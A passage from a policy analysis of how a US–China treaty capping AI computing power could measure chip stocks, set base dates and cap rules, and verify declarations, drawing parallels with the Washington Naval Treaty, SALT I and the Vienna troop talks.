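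Forecast gaps are also smaller when measured in bandwidth. If Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM, the 100-fold gap in peak operations that Epoch AI projects for 2028 is 32-fold in bandwidth. For each gigabyte of memory, Nvidia's chips would provide 9 times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's but only 2.9 times the bandwidth.

The bandwidth gap is 71 to 1 in 2026, so China would more than halve it in two years. Huawei's actual position this year is better, because it also has chips that use slower memory and a stockpile of foreign HBM. Counting all 1.5 million of its chips gives a bandwidth gap of about 18 to 1, compared with 26 to 1 in operations.

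A bandwidth limit also has loopholes, because some chips keep their working memory on the processor and use no HBM. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Groq's LPU, which can move data at 150 TB/s. A treaty that counted only HBM bandwidth would let a country install any number of these chips. If it also counted on-chip memory, negotiators would need a rule for ordinary GPUs, which have some too.

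China could benefit from a different loophole. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT use the same processor, but the 950PR has 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth and the 950DT has 4 TB/s, so a country could install 2.5 times as many 950PRs as 950DTs under the same bandwidth limit. The 950PR is suited to prefill, the first stage of inference, in which a model processes the user's input. Prefill needs more arithmetic and less bandwidth than generating the answer.

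### Electric power

Power is the easiest unit to check from a distance. Inspectors could estimate it from satellite images, as Epoch AI does, and add readings from utility meters. They wouldn't need to know which chips were inside, but in a mixed data center they would have to separate the power used by AI servers from the power used by ordinary ones.

A treaty that capped power would have to specify whether it counted the chips alone, all the computing equipment or the whole site, including cooling. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power needed for 15 million H100e at over 10 GW, or roughly 0.7 kW each, which is about what a single H100 is rated to draw. But Epoch AI lists the New Carlisle site at about 1.1 GW of power capacity for 700,000 H100e, or 1.6 kW each. Part of that difference comes from the type of chip, but much of it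 probably comes from what each figure includes.

For the national estimates in the first table, the American average is 1.2 kW per H100e, between the rates at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2. The Chinese total has three parts:

- Chinese-made chips, at Horinger's 2.1 kW per H100e, need 1.9 GW.
- H20s, at the 5.3 kW per H100e that Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site implies, need 1.2 GW.
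- Other Nvidia chips, including smuggled ones, need 1.1 GW at the American average.

The two Colossus sites range from 0.85 to 1.5 kW per H100e. At those rates, the United States would need 13 to 22 GW, and the power ratio would be between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1.

China's share is larger when measured in electricity than in computing power because its chips are less efficient. Under a freeze on electricity use, each new generation of more efficient chips would let American companies do more computing with the same electricity. Chinese companies would gain less unless they could buy Nvidia's chips or Huawei's improved as quickly.

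### Measured performance

Inspectors could run the same task on each type of chip, instead of relying on specifications, and multiply the result by the number of those chips installed. This would account for memory, networking and software together, but the total would depend heavily on the task.

DeepSeek's published tests of its own models are a good example. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B200 by reading points off DeepSeek's charts. On paper the B200 performs 5.6 times as many 8-bit operations per second and has twice the bandwidth. The test used 64 chips of each type and the same settings, and varied the number of users each chip served at once:

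| Users per chip | Ascend 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Ascend's output as a share of the B200's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With only eight users per chip, neither chip has enough work to use its full capacity, so the B200 has little advantage. That advantage grows as each chip serves more users. Serving only eight users per chip is too expensive for a large company, and 钛媒体 infers from the speed of DeepSeek's live service that DeepSeek serves closer to 64. At that load, the Ascend would do about 47% as much work as a B200, although its rated 8-bit speed is only 18% of the B200's.

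DeepSeek's revenue figures suggest a lower share. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* that at 80% load an Ascend earns 117.9 yuan an hour, 37% of the 318.1 yuan that an unnamed rival chip earns. 赵 thinks the rival is a B200 or the related GB200. Even if the share is 37%, measuring in H100e would understate the Ascend's value for this kind of inference by about half.

A training test would probably have the opposite effect, since Cunningham's model puts the training performance of Huawei's older 910C well below its H100e rating. A treaty based on measured performance could therefore rate Huawei's chips higher than H100e does, or much lower, depending on the chip and the test.

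Chipmakers also choose tests that suit their products. The Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX reported that its Tiangai 300 outperformed Nvidia's H200 on selected inference tasks, according to DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis warns in *About InferenceX* that participants in fixed tests often submit software built for the test that doesn't reflect normal use. Its own InferenceX benchmark is open and reproducible, and includes a simulation of long coding sessions. A treaty body could run a similar benchmark, but it would need access to working chips from both countries.

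Better software can also raise measured capacity without any change in hardware. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one software package and 9,228 with another. If inspectors measured each chip only once, a country could raise its real capacity almost fivefold without getting closer to its limit. Retesting every year would force a country at its limit to switch off working chips whenever its programmers improved the software. China probably has more to gain from one-time testing, because Huawei's software is younger and has more room to improve.

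Some recent proposals would limit the models themselves. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability.

### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, a unit that falls between paper specifications and a full test. It compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as operations per second. A measure that includes memory should rate the H20 much closer to the H100 than H100e does. Including communication could also raise Huawei's rating, since Huawei links more chips in a single system than Nvidia does, but only if those links perform well in practice.

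The index gives a very different picture of growth. As Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. (Agentic inference means running models that carry out long tasks in many steps.) If both figures describe the whole installed stock and few chips were retired, the new chips can be compared with the old ones:

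- Starting from 1 unit of each, new chips added 1.6 units of 8-bit computing and 3.6 units of inference capacity.
- Dividing 3.6 by 1.6 gives 2.25, so for the same number of 8-bit operations, the new chips provide about 2.25 times as much agentic inference as the old ones.

Under a freeze on operations, a country could still more than double its agentic inference capacity by replacing all its chips with ones like those added last year.

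The index would probably increase China's share on the day of signing, because of the H20s. But most new chips go to the United States, and new chips gain the most under the index. American capacity would therefore grow faster on the index than in H100e until the treaty took effect, when a freeze based on the index would stop that growth. Both governments would also have to agree on how much weight the index gives to memory, arithmetic and communication, and on when to revise the formula.

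### One replacement cycle

Suppose a treaty froze both countries' stocks at their end-of-2025 levels, and each country then replaced every chip with one of its current flagships. American companies would install B300s, at 2.5 H100e each, and Chinese companies would install Ascend 950DTs, at 0.5. The table shows each country's computing power afterwards. The figures for the power limit use the power per H100e at Colossus 2 and Horinger, and assume that the new Ascends are no more efficient than those at Horinger.

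| What the treaty freezes | United States (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before replacement | 15.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Number of chips | 32.5 | 2.5 | 13 to 1 |
| Electric power | 21.2 | 2.0 | 11 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.7 | 1.6 | 10 to 1 |
| Peak operations | 15.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 to 1 |

China's share on the day of signing is larger when measured in chips than in computing power. But under a freeze on chip numbers, both countries could replace old chips with newer ones, which would more than double US computing power and raise China's by about a quarter. American companies could also finish sooner, because replacing 13 million chips would take a little over two years of Nvidia's 2026 output, while 4.9 million Ascends would take more than three years of Huawei's.

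The result depends on which chips China can buy. If it filled its 4.9 million places with imported H200s, it would have 4.9 million H100e and the ratio would fall to 6.6 to 1, lower than at the start. Much of China's stock is H20s and weak domestic chips, so each replacement would add a lot of computing power. A limit on chip numbers would make US export policy more important, because China would want the best available chip in every place.

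Under the bandwidth limit, China's computing power falls because the 950DT has more bandwidth per operation than much of China's existing stock. China's total bandwidth stays the same, so the drop would matter more for training than for inference. If Chinese companies installed the 950PR instead, which has slow memory, they could have about 4 million H100e within the same limit, but they would need 8 million chips.

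The following generation of chips would widen the gap under a chip limit. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's Rubin performs about 2.6 times as many 4-bit operations as a B300, while Huawei plans to double performance from the 950 to the 960. Together, these changes would raise the ratio from 13:1 to about 17:1.

A power limit would have a larger effect. If Nvidia's claim of a 5.4-fold efficiency gain for Rubin is right, the American total would rise from about 21 million to 114 million H100e on the same 18 GW. Huawei's 960 will have to get most of its extra speed from more silicon, which normally needs more electricity. The American lead would be more than 50 to 1 if Huawei's efficiency stayed the same, and almost 30 to 1 if it doubled.

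Older hardware trends show that units can also diverge over time. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that a chip's operations per second doubled about every 2.3 years, but its memory bandwidth only about every 4.1 years. At those rates, a chip bought four years later performs about 3.3 times as many operations per second but has only twice the bandwidth. If that pattern held, a country under a bandwidth freeze could still increase its operations per second by roughly two-thirds by replacing its chips with ones four years newer. The change from Blackwell to Rubin breaks the pattern, because bandwidth rises from 8 to 22 TB/s, a slightly larger proportional increase than in 4-bit operations.

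### Making up for weaker chips with more of them

An opposing argument, associated with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, is that a country with abundant energy can make up for weak chips by using more of them. On this view, comparisons of individual chips exaggerate the American lead, and a treaty based on those comparisons would do the same.

Huawei's large systems give this argument some support. In a comment on ChinaTalk's article disputing Huang's view, one reader points to the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips. It reportedly performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second and has 1,229 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's standard 72-chip system, if fitted with B200s, would perform about 162 quadrillion operations per second and have 576 TB/s of bandwidth. Huawei's system is about twice as powerful by both measures, but it needs more than five times as many chips.

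Cost is a smaller obstacle for inference than for training. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar.

A system's performance depends on how fast its chips can exchange data, as well as how many it has. All 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can communicate at full speed at the same time. Huawei's next system will link up to 8,192 chips, but messages between distant ones will pass through shared and possibly congested connections. Epoch AI thinks good software could keep most of the traffic between nearby chips, especially for models that divide their work among many specialized parts. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements needed to judge how well this works.

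The more serious problem is that Huawei can't make enough chips. Matching Nvidia's 23 million H100e in 2026 would take about 46 million Ascend 950s, 30 times Huawei's expected output of all models. Those Ascends would need about 48 GW at Horinger's rate, compared with 20 GW for the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2's rate. China might be able to supply the extra 28 GW, but Huawei would still lack the memory to build the chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese makers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

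Huang's argument would be stronger if Chinese factories overcame the memory shortage. China would then have good reason to reject limits on chip numbers or power, since it would need more of both than the United States for the same amount of computing. A limit on operations would let it use as many weak chips and as much electricity as it needed to reach its allowance.

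## How the base date and the cap rule decide who gains

Even if negotiators agreed to count chips by territory and in H100e, they would still have to choose a date for measuring each stock and a rule for turning the measurements into limits. No treaty has made these choices, so the gains below come from applying possible dates and rules to the stock scenarios for 2025 to 2030, with an illustrative signing date at the end of 2026.

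### Three base dates

The base date could be in the past, on the day of signature or in the future. This table gives the stocks in millions of H100e and what a freeze would mean at signature:

| Base date | United States | China | Ratio | Effect of a freeze at signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 to 1 | United States switches off 26.3, China 1.8 |
| End of 2026 | 41.3 | 3.8 | 11 to 1 | Both stop growing |
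| End of 2028, tight controls | 210.8 | 5.5 | 38 to 1 | United States may still add 169.5, China 1.7 |
| End of 2028, open imports | 210.8 | 13.0 | 16 to 1 | United States may still add 169.5, China 9.2 |

With a past base date, a freeze would require the United States to switch off 64% of its capacity and China 47%. China gets a better ratio from this date than from the later ones, and neither country can raise its baseline by building during the talks.

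Moving the base date back another year would shrink both baselines but probably not change the ratio. At the end of 2024 the United States had roughly 6 million H100e and China roughly 0.8 million, judging by the same sales, smuggling and growth estimates. But negotiators who chose an old date would also depend on old surveys, and the list of supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues compiled for early 2025 would give a ratio of only 5 to 1.

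If negotiators measured the stocks at signature, they would have to prevent a rush to add computing power before the treaty took effect. The SALT I agreement on missiles, signed on May 26, 1972, banned new land-based launchers only from July 1. The State Department (1972) told the president that both sides had agreed not to do anything in the interval that the agreement would prohibit. At the average rate forecast for 2027, American companies would add about 5.4 million H100e in an interval that long, more than China's whole stock.

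If the base date is in the future, countries gain by building before it arrives. Under a freeze, every chip installed by then raises the country's limit for as long as the treaty lasts, so companies would have a reason to install chips they didn't yet need. The country that builds faster gains more. Moving the date from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027 would raise the American baseline from 41.3 million to 96.3 million H100e, and China's from 3.8 million to between 4.2 and 7.2 million.

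The two Chinese figures differ by 3 million imported H200s. Washington could therefore hold down China's baseline by refusing export licenses until the base date had passed. Beijing could raise it by about 16% just by letting in the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong.

Naval powers faced a similar problem after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set ratios for battleships but not for smaller warships. Japan was soon building so many smaller warships that it would have received a much higher ratio for them if the next conference had also based its ratios on existing strength.

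### Four cap rules

Negotiators could combine each base date with a freeze, a fixed ratio, a common ceiling or equal additions. The fixed ratio used here stops either country from moving the ratio in its own favor, and the common ceiling used here equals the American stock on the base date. Equal additions would let each country keep its stock from the base date and add the same amount every year, set here at 2 million H100e, slightly more than China adds in 2026.

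The next table shows the stocks at the end of 2030 in millions of H100e, with the American figure first. Each country builds as much as the scenario and the treaty allow.

| Rule | Base date | Tight controls | Ratio | Open imports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | None | 440 and 19.5 | 23 to 1 | 440 and 36 | 12 to 1 |
| Freeze | 2025 | 15 and 2 | 7.5 to 1 | 15 and 2 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Freeze | 2026 | 41 and 3.8 | 11 to 1 | 41 and 3.8 | 11 to 1 |
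| Freeze | 2028 | 211 and 5.5 | 38 to 1 | 211 and 13 | 16 to 1 |
| Fixed ratio | 2025 | 146 and 19.5 | 7.5 to 1 | 270 and 36 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Fixed ratio | 2026 | 212 and 19.5 | 11 to 1 | 391 and 36 | 11 to 1 |
| Fixed ratio | 2028 | 440 and 11.5 | 38 to 1 | 440 and 27 | 16 to 1 |
| Common ceiling | 2025 | 15 and 15 | 1 to 1 | 15 and 15 | 1 to 1 |
| Common ceiling | 2026 | 41 and 19.5 | 2 to 1 | 41 and 36 | 1.1 to 1 |
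| Common ceiling | 2028 | 211 and 19.5 | 11 to 1 | 211 and 36 | 6 to 1 |
| Equal additions | 2025 | 25 and 9.5 | 2.6 to 1 | 25 and 12 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Equal additions | 2026 | 49 and 9.5 | 5 to 1 | 49 and 12 | 4 to 1 |
| Equal additions | 2028 | 215 and 9.5 | 23 to 1 | 215 and 17 | 13 to 1 |

The base date can matter as much as the cap rule. Under tight controls, a common ceiling set at the end of 2028 leaves the United States with the same 11-to-1 lead as a freeze at the end of 2026.

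Who gains also depends on whether a government cares about its own capacity or its position relative to the other country. A freeze at the end of 2025 would give China a better ratio in 2030 than no treaty would, but China would have only 2 million H100e instead of 20 to 36 million. Japan's chief delegate in Washington, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a similar trade. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō saw that limits on Japan's navy would also make the Americans reduce theirs.

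Under a fixed ratio, the base date determines which country the cap restrains. A ratio of 7.5 or 11 to 1 would restrain the United States, which would otherwise pull further ahead. A ratio of 38 to 1, measured at the end of 2028, would restrain China just as its memory production began to grow rapidly.

A fixed ratio could also give Washington a reason to sell China more chips. At 11 to 1, every H100e that reaches China lets the United States add 11. In the table, open imports raise the American limit for 2030 from 212 million to 391 million.

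If both countries get the same annual allowance and use all of it, the absolute difference between them stays constant while the ratio falls. An allowance of 2 million a year would cut American additions by 92% from their 2026 level and leave China's pace almost unchanged. With an allowance of 20 million, the United States could keep building at about three-quarters of its 2026 rate, but China couldn't use the full amount before 2030 in any of the scenarios. The American lead in 2030 would then be about 6 to 1 under tight controls.

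### Whether a freeze locks in the American lead

The argument that a freeze favors the United States depends on four premises:

1. The United States has a large lead on the base date.
2. A freeze would keep the lead at that size.
3. Without a freeze, the lead would shrink.
4. A lead in computing power produces a lead in AI.

Every credible estimate supports the claim that the lead is large, although its size depends on what negotiators count.

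The unit of the cap partly determines whether the US lead would stay the same size. If a treaty froze the number of chips, American companies could extend their lead by installing better ones. SALT I had the same weakness. It froze missile launchers, but both sides could still put more warheads on each missile and expand their bomber forces, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains.

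Allies can also upset a frozen balance. In a statement accompanying the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the part of SALT I that limited offensive missiles, the Soviet Union claimed the right to more submarines if America's NATO allies built more of their own. The United States rejected the claim. China could make a similar claim about data centers in Japan or the Gulf that serve American companies.

The claim that the lead would otherwise shrink is the least certain. Without a treaty, the ratio in 2030 would be 23 to 1 under tight controls, 12 to 1 with open imports and 3 to 1 if an American slowdown coincided with a Chinese surge. A freeze at 11 to 1 would reduce the United States' expected relative lead under tight controls, change it little with open imports and increase it greatly in the slowdown and surge scenario. It would also hold the absolute gap at 37.5 million H100e, whereas under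 tight controls or open imports the gap would exceed 400 million.

The missile freeze had the opposite effect, because the Soviet Union was building faster. On the day it was signed, the United States had 1,054 operational land-based launchers and none under construction, while the Soviet Union had about 1,618 operational or under construction. The agreement also allowed the Soviet Union 950 submarine missiles and the United States 710.

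The United States gave up little in the short run under these unequal limits. *Special SALT BriefNotes*, a May 1972 background note, explains that the United States had no active program to add submarine missiles, apart from fitting new warheads. The Soviet Union was producing eight or nine submarines a year and could have had more than 1,000 submarine missiles within five years. In AI computing power, by contrast, the United States is ahead and building faster. At 2026 rates, a freeze would stop about 15 times as much American construction as Chinese.

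SALT I was also meant to last only five years. A compute freeze of that length would stop countries from installing chips but not from building chip factories, unless its terms banned that too. China could use the time to expand its memory production, then add chips quickly when the freeze ended. This would make a temporary freeze less attractive to Washington than it looks from the frozen ratio alone.

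The last premise, that more computing power means better AI, is only partly true. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for at least one of its developers to match American training runs, not parity. Using SemiAnalysis data, CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025, and it thought China might keep pace with clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips.

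Under a freeze at 3.8 million H100e, China would have enough capacity on paper for two sites the size of Colossus 2. To build them, it would have to take chips away from other users, and many of those chips are H20s or weak domestic processors that are poorly suited to training. The size of the largest American training run would matter more to China's leading developer than the national ratio.

A freeze at signature would preserve the United States' current lead, but the country would give up the larger lead it expects to build. American negotiators would find this attractive mainly if they doubted their country could keep building, or expected Chinese factories to catch up after 2030.

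### Whether a common ceiling favors China

The opposite argument is that equal limits favor the country that starts behind. It also has four premises:

1. Both countries have the same limit.
2. The limit is low enough to restrain the United States.
3. China can fill the room below it.
4. American companies can't make up for the loss elsewhere.

How much a fixed ceiling restrains the United States depends on where it is set. The American stock at the end of 2025 was roughly 14 million H100e, if the United States held Epoch AI's 72% of the world's 20 million. Under a ceiling of 14 million, the United States would have to switch off 27 million H100e at the end of 2026, about two-thirds of its stock. A ceiling of 200 million wouldn't restrain it until late 2028.

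How long China would need to reach 14 million depends mainly on its annual additions. The rates below are Epoch AI's forecasts of Huawei's output in 2028 (1 million) and, in an optimistic case, 2030 (12 to 18 million). The time needed is the room below the ceiling divided by the annual rate:

| China's starting stock | Room below 14 million | At 1 million a year | At 12 million a year | At 18 million a year |
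|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million (end of 2025) | 12.0 million | 12 years | 12 months | 8 months |
| 2.8 million (end of 2025, with rented chips but fewer smuggled ones) | 11.2 million | 11 years | 11 months | 7 months |
| 3.8 million (end of 2026) | 10.2 million | 10 years | 10 months | 7 months |

The slow case is worse for China than it looks, because the calculation assumes that chips never wear out. If each chip lasted five years, a country adding 1 million H100e a year could never hold more than about 5 million, so a ceiling of 14 million would have no practical effect on China.

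The fast case takes less than a year, but China can't start at that speed. It would reach 14 million around mid-2030 in the tight-controls scenario, or in early 2029 with open imports.

The ceiling could make it much easier for China to import chips. American companies would have 27 million H100e of chips that they could no longer run at home, more than two and a half times what China could add before reaching its limit. Unless the treaty required companies to destroy these chips, or export controls kept the chips out of China, the surplus could bring China up to its limit within months. The Washington treaty had rules for disposing of the battleships each navy gave up, and a compute treaty with a low ceiling would need similar rules for chips.

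If the treaty counted only chips on each party's territory, American companies could offset some of the loss by moving surplus chips to other countries.

A low ceiling therefore favors China in almost every respect, but China could soon use its full allowance only with imports or much larger factories. Equal limits on training have a similar effect even without a cap on stocks. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sets the same training limits for every party, and they acknowledge that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept this because they think racing to build superintelligence is more dangerous.

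### Compute ratios in American policy

Some American officials already treat the ratio as a target, though only for deciding which chips to sell to China. In an August 2025 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), John Moolenaar, asked the Commerce Department to limit China's total computing power to 10% of America's. He proposed that the government approve only chips slightly better than the best China could make in quantity, and that it also consider how much they would add to China's total. The intelligence agencies would assess China's chip production every year.

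The letter says the United States should maintain "an overwhelming and ever-widening gap" in computing power. A fixed 10% limit would widen the gap only in absolute terms. If US computing power grew from 40 million to 200 million H100e and China's from 4 million to 20 million, the difference would rise from 36 million to 180 million, but the ratio would still be 10 to 1.

Moolenaar defines China's total as its own chip production plus the chips sold to it. By ChinaTalk's figures, legal imports and Chinese-made chips came to 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 9% of the American stock, so some sales to China would have been allowed. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips would have raised the share to 13% and blocked those sales.

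The limit would also loosen as the United States built more. Under tight controls, 10% of the American stock at the end of 2028 would be 21 million H100e. China would have 5.5 million, so it could import more than 15 million H100e, although the limit on chip quality would still apply.

Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio of US to Chinese AI computing power at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in April 2026 and suggest a slightly lower target, around 8 or 9 to 1, to leave room for exports. They criticize the January 2026 export rule, which lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do. That limit is far more generous to China than the current ratio of the two countries' stocks. They also contrast ratio targets with the Biden administration's goal of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

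A US government that wanted at least a 10-to-1 lead in computing power could accept a freeze at the end of 2026. It would probably reject a freeze at the end of 2025, which would set the ratio at 7.5 to 1, as well as any common ceiling low enough to matter. Chinese negotiators would be very unlikely to accept a treaty modeled on Moolenaar's proposal, which limits only China.

### Japan's case against 5:5:3

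In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan limit their battleships and battle cruisers in the ratio 10:10:6. The State Department told the US ambassador in Tokyo by telegram that the United States had "taken the existing naval strength as it stands" rather than choosing a ratio for Japan. That strength included the work already done on unfinished ships. Hughes wrote that Japan's share on this basis was nearer 5 than 6, so the offer was generous.

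1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) reports that Japan's delegates initially put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5. This gave Japan about 70% of American strength, compared with about 50% by Hughes's count. Much of the difference probably came from unfinished ships, because the United States had a large building program.

Both navies also had military reasons for the ratios they wanted. Japanese planners thought they needed at least 70% of the American fleet to win a war in the western Pacific. The US Navy's assessment was similar, so American negotiators insisted on 60%. Katō argued in public that Japan's geographical position entitled it to slightly more than 60%.

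Japan eventually accepted 60%. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. In return, the powers agreed not to build new fortifications on certain Pacific islands, including American ones, which made it harder for the US Navy to operate near Japan. A telegram from the US ambassador, Warren, shows that Japan's foreign minister intended to give way on the ratio as part of this wider settlement.

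The compromise didn't last. In early 1934 Japan's new foreign minister, Hirota, told parliament it was doubtful "whether it is rational to limit naval strength by ratios", according to Grew, the US ambassador. That December, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

Chinese negotiators could similarly object that existing stocks reflect years of US export controls, so freezing the compute ratio would make a temporary American policy permanent. They might also ask for a higher ratio because Chinese chips do less training work than their H100e ratings suggest. On nuclear weapons, China has refused to negotiate from a position of inferiority. In July 2020 its chief arms-control official, Fu Cong, said that China would gladly join US–Russian talks if the United States came down to China's level. If Beijing took the same position on compute, it would prefer a common ceiling.

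A compute treaty could also compensate the country that accepted less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war to stop it from building superintelligence. The resulting agreement mostly restrains and monitors the United States, but it might still give China access to the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. Such benefits would presumably matter more to China if the treaty also froze its own growth.

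### Unfinished data centers and undelivered chips

Hughes's method gave each navy partial credit for ships under construction, so a half-finished battleship counted as about half a ship. This led to a dispute over the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes wanted to scrap as unfinished. Japanese newspapers insisted it was already in service, according to the Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio*.

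Japan kept the *Mutsu*, which was on the boundary between finished and unfinished, and this changed the limits for all three navies. The other two wanted new ships to preserve the ratio. When Hughes proposed that the United States finish two battleships, Britain objected that it had nothing comparable (Navy General Board). The final treaty let the United States finish two ships and Britain build two new ones, and both had to give up older ships in exchange.

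SALT I had a simpler rule. Each side could finish the land-based launchers it was actively building on the day of signature, but it couldn't start new ones or resume construction it had already suspended.

If applied to data centers, this rule would help the United States most. Goodnight, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, all in the United States, should together have up to 9.2 million H100e by January 2028. China's planned additions at Ulanqab and Horinger, plus DeepSeek's new site, come to about 0.4 million. If the treaty let companies finish only these sites, the US–China ratio would rise from 11 to 1 to about 12 to 1. If the exemption covered every building already under construction, American companies might be able to install most of the 55 million H100e forecast for 2027. It would then have nearly the same effect as moving the base date from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027.

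Partial credit would reduce this advantage, but a half-finished data center is harder to measure than a half-finished ship. The building may be complete while the racks are empty. It could then count in full if inspectors measured completion by the power supply, but it would not count at all if they measured installed chips, even though its owner could fill it within months.

Listing the unfinished sites fairly would also be hard. A chart by Federal Reserve staff of AI clusters planned through 2030 leaves out China because the staff had too little information about its projects. A treaty that gave credit for announced projects would reward the country whose companies announce more, and could encourage both countries to announce sites they didn't intend to build.

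Orders are even easier to inflate. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s. Counting 2 million of them as Chinese would raise China's end-of-2026 baseline from 3.8 million to 5.8 million H100e and reduce the American lead from 11:1 to 7:1. But most of these chips may never arrive, since both governments have restricted the trade and Nvidia has stopped shipping them. ChinaTalk therefore left pending H200 orders out of its estimate.

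Orders for Chinese chips are more likely to turn into deliveries. Huawei based its forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026 on existing orders for the Ascend 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Even so, Huawei's orders reflect customer demand and don't establish how many chips it can make.

The easiest rule to apply would count every finished chip, installed or not, for the country where it is on the base date, and give no credit for orders or empty buildings. Companies with half-built data centers would lose the most, and most of those companies are American. Washington might therefore ask for a SALT-style exemption, and Beijing could demand a higher ratio or more imports in return.

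## Declaring and checking the starting stock

A researcher can publish a range and revise it a month later, but a treaty limit has to be one number that both governments accept. For the end of 2025, the outside estimates put between 1.65 million and 2.96 million H100e in China, depending on how many chips smugglers brought in. To get from that range to a baseline, the two governments would have to go through roughly four steps:

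1. Each government declares the chips it holds on the base date, by type, number and location.
2. The governments exchange these lists and compare them with their own intelligence.
3. Inspectors count the chips at declared sites and search suspected sites for undeclared ones.
4. The governments correct the lists and negotiate a figure for whatever they can't resolve.

Outside estimates would still be useful in the second step, because a government that receives a list needs something to compare it with.

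### Who gains from a false declaration

Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and can misstate the total by 20 without getting caught. The table shows how much it could end up with, including hidden chips:

| Rule | Declares 100 | Declares 120 | Declares 80 and hides 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Common ceiling of 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Both countries halve their stocks | 50 | 60 | 60 |

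Under a freeze, a country gains by exaggerating its stock, because it can later build the chips it claimed but never had. Hiding chips adds no capacity, though it keeps them away from inspectors. Under a common ceiling, exaggerating gains nothing, but hiding chips lets a country exceed the limit. A country that starts below the ceiling gets this benefit only once it has built up to the limit. A percentage cut rewards both exaggerating and hiding.

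Exaggeration is easier to catch than hidden chips, because a government has to show inspectors the chips it claims to own, while inspectors have to find hidden chips themselves. A government that wanted to exaggerate could try moving the same chips from site to site or passing off weak chips as strong ones. An H20 that inspectors accepted as an H100 would count for almost seven times its real H100e.

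The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. In that draft, which sets no national baselines, the rule stops owners from writing off chips that still work. Under a freeze, though, counting broken chips would raise a country's limit, so companies would have a reason to keep them until the base date.

In July 1988 the Soviet defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, warned Warsaw Pact colleagues against understating or overstating their forces. According to the *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988), he said the West already knew the Pact's strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. Western intelligence would therefore notice if the published figures were too low, and on-site inspections would reveal if they were too high. Intelligence about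 chips may be much less precise, since the high estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times the low one.

### The Vienna talks

From 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over troop cuts in Central Europe. Both eventually accepted a ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops each, but they couldn't agree on how many the East already had. Brady's *Negotiating European Security* (1981) reports that the East declared 805,000 for January 1976, while Western estimates were more than 150,000 higher. To reach the ceiling, the East would have had to withdraw 105,000 troops by its own count and more than 260,000 by the West's.

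The two sides may have been counting different people. The West counted everyone in army uniform, and the East counted everyone doing work that normally belonged to ground forces. More detailed lists in 1978 showed that the disagreement was greatest over Soviet and Polish troops, but new data in 1980 left the gap about the same size. The West then wanted figures for each division, which the East called an attempt to learn how its forces were organized.

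Eastern negotiators also proposed rules that would have made the dispute less important or settled it in their favor. At first they wanted both sides to cut by about 17%, so a disagreement over 150,000 troops would have changed the Eastern cut by only about 26,000. In November 1980 they proposed a three-year freeze based on the data already exchanged, which would have written their figures into the agreement.

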